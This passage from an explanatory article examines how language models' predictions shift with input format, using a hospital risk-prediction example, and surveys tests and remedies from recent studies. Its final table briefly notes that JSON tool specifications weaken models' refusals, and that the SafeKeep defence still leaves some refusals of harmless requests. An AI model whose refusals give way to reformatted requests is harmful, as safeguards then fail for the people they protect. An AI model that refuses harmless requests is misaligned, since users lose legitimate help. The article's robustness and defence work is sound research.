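The third test is to train a model without one template or site, then test it on the one left out. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, a language model, on each of the three collections with the line-break cue. It scored at least 0.995 macro-F1 on new abstracts from the same collection, but 0.333 on four other benchmarks without the cue. A model would also score 0.333 by giving every text the same label.

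A drop this large shows that what the model learned doesn't transfer, but the reason is unclear because a new hospital has different patients, doctors and equipment as well as different software. Holding out a template while keeping the patients the same is a cleaner test of format. Even then, a model that never used the old template as a shortcut may do worse because the new one is unfamiliar. A cue-conflict test can help distinguish shortcut use from unfamiliarity.

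A format-only baseline can't replace the transfer test. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, the HC3 detector tended to rely more on formatting where formatting predicted the label better (rank correlation 0.77). But the baseline did not predict how much performance newly trained detectors lost on other collections (rank correlation −0.24, not statistically significant). Ten collections are too few to estimate either relationship precisely.

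### Looking inside the model

The simplest internal check is to compare the tokens that two formats produce. If they are identical, the model can't respond to the difference. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on the collections where RoBERTa was nearly perfect. One model may therefore be unable to use a shortcut that another learned from the same files.

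If the tokens differ, researchers can check whether the model's internal numbers carry information about the format. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's internal summary of each prompt to identify which of ten formats the prompt used. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. Like the format-only baseline, this classifier shows only that the information is available, because a model may represent a format without the format affecting its answer.

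Changing a model's internal numbers and watching the output gives better evidence that the model uses them. Pan and colleagues did this by subtracting the effect of JSON specifications, and Mu and Chen did it by blocking features found by a sparse autoencoder. Such experiments need access to the model's weights and can damage its other abilities. Behavioural tests work on any model and measure the decisions that matter to patients, but they find only the cues that someone thought to change. Inspecting the model's internals can suggest other cues to test, for example by revealing features that respond to section headings.

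### Checks in operation

Once a model is in use, the hospital should store the exact text of the prompt, the template version, the model version and the settings with every prediction. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a jump in alerts came from sicker patients or from a new export format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping similar records for evaluations, and warns that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour without obviously changing the average score.

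Official standards in this area are still being drafted. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary guidance for testing language models in the United States. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act lists robustness and logging among the subjects on which the Commission has requested technical standards. A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, includes a companion draft on accuracy and robustness as part 2 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

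The hospital can also repeat the format test on a sample of live cases. Each week, it might rerun the records of 200 recent patients in the usual format and in one alternative, without showing the extra predictions to the staff treating them. If 7% of predictions changed with format in the original test, about 14 of the 200 should change. Chance alone would produce 25 or more changes in fewer than one week in 100, so a count that high would justify an investigation. Comparing the usual-format reruns with the original predictions would show whether the model had become less repeatable even when the format stayed the same.

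A change to the *schema*, the definition of a record's fields, calls for a full retest. New software might rename "lactate", report it in different units, or replace nulls with empty strings. The hospital can write last month's records with both the old and the new software, and compare the predictions patient by patient. Comparing this month's alerts with last month's would mix the effect of the new schema with differences between the patients.

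The hospital should also rerun the format-only baseline as new outcomes come in, because the changeover can create a cue that didn't exist before. If wards with sicker patients switch to the new software first, the new format will predict the label until the other wards switch too, and a model retrained on data from those months could learn that cue.

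## What reduces dependence on format?

Several remedies reduce dependence on format, but none removes every kind. Converting all records to one format makes predictions stable, though the model can still rely on a shortcut that goes unnoticed until that format changes. Averaging predictions over several versions of a record cancels the effects that differ between versions, but not those they share. Training on varied templates usually raises the worst scores, but large gaps between templates remain. The most complete remedy is to have other software make the prediction, which works best when the data are already in fields. Liu and colleagues tried telling a model to ignore order, which recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy.

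### One canonical format

A *canonical format* is a single layout into which software converts every record before the model receives it. Our hospital's software could parse each incoming record, sort the fields alphabetically, write all missing values the same way and print a key-value list. If c is the conversion, and s and s′ are two texts of the same record, then c(s) = c(s′), and therefore

f(c(s)) = f(c(s′))

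for any model f that gives repeatable answers. The invariance requirement then holds for every format that the software can parse, at almost no cost.

The timing of the conversion matters. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on the mixed records from the referral centre and the local hospital. If it converts them all to lists before training, the model can't learn to treat the curly bracket as a sign of risk. If it trains on the original files and converts records only afterwards, the model has already learned that lists mean low risk, so it gives every referral patient a stable prediction that is much too low.

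A model trained on records converted to the canonical format can still rely on position, and no test in that format would reveal this. Suppose the model takes the third value in the alphabetical list to be lactate. If the hospital later adds creatinine, heart rate moves into third place, and the model treats our patient's heart rate of 112 as her lactate.

In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) found this kind of hidden fragility in a different task, choosing labels such as "Location" for the columns of web tables. They fine-tuned models on one template and tested them on others, including a clean paraphrase and a version full of chatty filler. The models remained sensitive to the template even when training updated all their weights.

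Training on three templates instead of one made scores higher and steadier on templates the models had not seen. Training with three templates on a third of the data worked about as well as training with one template on all of it. But some of the gain may have come from more varied content rather than more varied templates, because Meng and colleagues also drew different sample values from a column for each version of its prompt.

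### Averaging over several versions

Instead of choosing one format, the hospital can write each record in N ways and average the model's probabilities:

p̄(y | r) = (1/N) × Σ p(y | sᵢ(r)).

Here r is the record, sᵢ is the i-th way of writing it, and y is a possible answer. *Mind Your Format* (2024) proposes this method for prompt templates, and its version picks the answer with the highest average probability.

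Suppose our patient's record arrives as JSON from the referral centre. Her measurements support a risk of 0.40, but the model adds 0.15 because of the curly bracket, then shifts the estimate slightly up or down depending on the order of her fields. The table shows four orders.

| Field order | Measurements | Effect of bracket | Effect of order | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
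| 2 | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.03 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.06 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.01 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the decision from a single prompt depends on which order the hospital uses. Averaging over the four orders removes that dependence, but the average is still 0.15 too high. Without the bracket, she would be below the cutoff in all four orders, so the averaged decision is consistent but wrong.

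If the effects of order are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, averaging N versions reduces it to σ/√N. Averaging four versions halves the standard deviation, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter. The bracket contributes the same 0.15 to every version, so averaging more versions doesn't reduce its effect.

Including other notations would help with the bracket. If the hospital averaged each patient's predictions over JSON and a list, the bracket would add 0.075 to everyone's risk and no longer separate the two hospitals' patients. But blank fields and stock phrases inside a doctor's note would still appear in every version, so they could still affect the predictions.

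*Mind Your Format* reports that averaging predictions over several templates greatly reduced the variation due to templates in most settings. Averaging over N templates requires N times as many model runs, and small sets sometimes did worse because they included a bad template.

Combining answers to several versions of a prompt can improve accuracy only modestly. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer several rewordings of each question and took the most common answer. Across six benchmarks of 400 questions each, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a single answer (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7). The answers disagreed on 27.4% of questions when the wording varied and on 22.8% when the same prompt was repeated, so most of the disagreement came from the model's own randomness. Voting over identical prompts also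 helped, though significantly less. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that a gain of one or two points may not justify two to six times the cost. They reworded questions rather than reformatting records, so the gain for patient records could differ.

Averaging also can't correct mistakes that every version produces. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) compared the errors from different prompts on three language tasks. Of the questions that any of the compared prompts got wrong, about 40% were shared errors, though chance alone would produce some overlap.

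### Mixing formats within a prompt

A designer can vary the formats of the labeled examples in a prompt without running the model several times. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues call this *Mixture of Formats* in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (2025). They wrote each of five examples in a different style and asked the model to rewrite each one in another style. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on varied image styles discourages a model from associating a style with a label.

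The experiments covered four models and 16 text datasets, with ten ordinary prompts and ten mixed prompts for each. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B with its worst and best prompts on six datasets.

| Task | One format, worst to best | Mixed formats, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of stereotype | 81.1–86.0% | 88.0–90.0% |
| Detecting stereotypes | 13.9–22.9% | 71.2–79.5% |
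| Rating the similarity of sentences | 24.8–52.4% | 46.4–53.5% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 62.4–83.9% | 78.7–85.1% |
| Classifying toxic tweets | 44.3–66.6% | 47.9–63.9% |
| Counting words that contain a letter | 47.2–50.7% | 47.5–51.2% |

The gap between the worst and best formats shrank from 27.6 to 7.1 points for sentence similarity and from 21.5 to 6.4 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy at detecting stereotypes rose by more than 50 points, but the gap hardly changed, so something other than robustness to style must explain the rise, perhaps the instruction to rewrite the examples. Ngweta and colleagues also found cases where ordinary prompts had the smaller gap, and they don't know why.

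The comparison may overstate the method's benefit. Two prompts that each mix five styles are probably more alike than two prompts that each use a single style, so their scores should differ less even if the model is just as sensitive to format as before.

A hospital that mixes formats across its examples should choose each example's format at random, without regard to the label. If it wrote the examples of patients who needed intensive care as JSON and the others as lists, the model could learn to predict intensive care from the format rather than from the patient's data.

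### Training on varied templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of training for robustness. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with types of task not in the training data. They used several templates for each test dataset and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer.

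The most reliable method for the small models was to train on many templates but use only one in each *batch*, the group of examples used for a single weight update. Compared with training on one template per dataset, this raised the worst-template score from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, several methods that varied the templates lowered the worst-template score.

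Putting all of an example's templates in the same batch narrowed the gap between templates, but mostly by lowering the best scores. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that different templates pushed 57 to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions, so the updates partly cancelled out.

They also tested a *consistency loss*, which penalizes a model for giving different answers to two wordings of the same question:

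loss = λ₁ × ℓ(original) + λ₂ × ℓ(reworded) + λ₃ × D(p, q).

The first two terms are the usual penalties for wrong answers. D measures how far apart the model's output probabilities p and q are for the two wordings, and is zero if p and q are identical. The λs set the weight of each term.

Training with the consistency loss rarely did better than ordinary training on varied templates, and the same was true of a method that makes the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar. For the Llama models, the consistency loss made answers more alike on new examples from the training tasks, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at up to 40 to 57% of performance.

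*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024), which introduced this loss, had more success. Rewording had lowered models' accuracy at identifying what a user wanted and their F1 at extracting the details of the request. The paper's remedies recovered up to 59% and 69% of these drops, respectively, and the consistency loss beat plain training on reworded examples with a tenth as much added data. The models were fine-tuned for the tasks they were tested on. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for a single prediction is in a similar position, so it may benefit more than the 2026 comparison suggests.

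A consistency loss can only reduce dependence on features that differ between the two texts in each pair. If both texts are JSON and only the field order differs, the model can satisfy the loss and still rely on JSON's brackets.

Varying the answer format during training has similar benefits and limits. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trained models on the same questions in several answer formats, such as multiple choice and open answers. The models became more consistent, but even the larger models often got a question right in one format and wrong in another.

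### Training against the worst order

Lyu and colleagues' shuffled training used random field orders. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, looked for difficult orders instead. They worked with the order of labeled examples in a prompt, not the order of fields in a record. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. A small helper model proposes an order of the examples that raises the language model's loss.
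2. The language model updates its weights to lower its loss on that order.

The aim is to minimize the loss under the worst orders:

min over weights θ, max over orders π: average of ℓ(θ; π(examples), question, answer).

They trained on 13 text datasets with 150 examples each and tested on four other tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. For "Worst", they tried every possible order for each question and kept the lowest score.

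| Training | 2 examples, average | 2 examples, worst | 4 examples, average | 4 examples, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Random shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four examples, PEARL raised the worst score by 9 points, compared with about 1 point for random shuffling. But it also raised the average by 3.4 points, so the gap between average and worst shrank by only about a fifth, from 29.1 to 23.5 points.

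The method did much better in a synthetic task where a small model learned linear functions from scratch. With five examples, the error for the worst ordering of the examples fell from 5.03 to 1.33. Chen and colleagues discard the helper model after training, so the method adds no overhead when the model is in use, but it requires access to the weights.

Nobody has shown that the same approach works for rows and columns. Dong and colleagues suggest training a model on the harmful table layouts their search finds, but they didn't test this.

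### Encoders for rows and columns

A separate network can also give the model information about a table's structure. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TaMo, in which this network receives the table as a *hypergraph*. Each cell is a point, and each row or column is a group of points. Reordering the rows or columns of a simple table doesn't change the groups. The network exchanges information between cells and their groups, then averages everything into one list of numbers. The language model receives this list like an extra token before the table's text.

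Li and colleagues tested TaMo on StructQA, their set of 7,500 questions about the structure of 500 tables, such as which value is in a given row and column. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B.

| Training of the language model | Text only | Text and TaMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (its weights stay frozen) | 37.8% | 59.1% |
| A small set of added weights | 45.7% | 70.8% |
| All weights | 62.7% | 71.6% |

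The text-only version in the first row has trained tokens in front of the prompt, so both versions learned from the dataset. The advantage is smallest when training updates the whole language model. GPT-4.1 scored 60.3% on the same questions without training on them, and beat the best version of TaMo by 22 points on questions about Wikipedia tables. An encoder attached to an old open model may therefore be a worse choice than a stronger model without one.

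*RoTA* replaces TaMo's single extra token with three, one each for cells, rows and columns. Assigning the encoder's outputs to three groups at random was less accurate than grouping them by role, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more tokens. The next table compares the two systems on StructQA, using a frozen Llama 2 7B and *RoTA*'s reproduction of TaMo.

| System | Original tables | Rows and columns permuted | Answers that stayed the same |
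|---|---|---|---|
| TaMo | 59.87% | 53.27% | 50.60% |
| *RoTA* | 65.37% | 57.27% | 55.00% |

*RoTA* is more accurate than TaMo in both conditions, but permuting the tables lowers its accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 6.6 for TaMo. RoTA's higher share of unchanged answers may partly reflect its higher accuracy, since a system that gives more correct answers has more answers that can stay the same when the tables are permuted.

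The test permuted only the text, while the encoder kept receiving the original table. It shows that the language model still depends heavily on the order of the text, even when it also receives unchanged structural information. The test didn't cover reordering the table itself, which could also change the encoder's input because *RoTA* identifies rows by their position.

Some of the drop may come from errors in the answer key rather than format sensitivity. Three of StructQA's five question types refer to a row by its number. Unless that number is written in the row and moves with it, shuffling the rows changes the correct answer, but the answer key stays the same.

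### Leaving the prediction to other software

If our patient's data are already in fields, the hospital doesn't need to serialize them to predict her risk. A conventional tabular model receives 112 as the value of the heart-rate column, so its prediction doesn't depend on a notation or template. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) describes how TabPFN makes predictions directly from a table of labeled rows and a new row, without fitting a separate model for each task. Liu and colleagues found that TabPFN's predictions still depend slightly on order. Using a tabular model instead of a language model may not reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' intensive care data, XGBoost predicted deaths better than the best language model.

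A language model could still choose which program to run or explain the result. How much formatting matters then depends largely on whether the language model can change the prediction. In *Make Still Further Progress* (2025), software finds past cases similar to the new one and collects predictions from several tabular models, and then a language model combines them into a final answer. This keeps the raw fields out of the prompt, but the list of predictions has its own format and order. A stricter design would have ordinary software copy the tabular model's risk score into the report and let the language model write only the explanation. The score would then stay the same whatever the format, though the wording of the explanation might still vary, and a bad explanation could mislead a doctor.

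For questions about whole tables, having the language model write code also reduces dependence on format, as it did for long tool outputs. The language model can still choose the wrong column when it writes the code. The language model may also have to extract values from doctors' notes before a tabular model can use them, but staff can check an extracted value against the note.

Using a conventional model for the prediction instead of a language model doesn't remove cues from record-keeping. Conventional models have predicted deaths from the timing of tests or from billing charges.

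### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which problem the tests reveal.

| Problem | Remedy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New software exports the same data in another format | Canonical format | Shortcuts the model has already learned |
| Predictions change with field order | Average over several orders, or shuffle fields in training | Cues present in every order |
| Predictions change with the order of examples in the prompt | Train against difficult orders | Most of the gap between average and worst |
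| Notation predicts the label in the training data | Convert all records before training | Cues in blank fields, length and wording |
| The model loses track of rows and columns | Use code, or add a table encoder | Wrong choices of column, or dependence on the text's order |
| JSON tool specifications weaken refusals | Judge requests from plain-text specifications, as SafeKeep does | Some refusals of harmless requests |
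| Predictions rely on record-keeping habits | Remove the fields that carry them, or retest when habits change | Lost information, or the risk of a sudden change |
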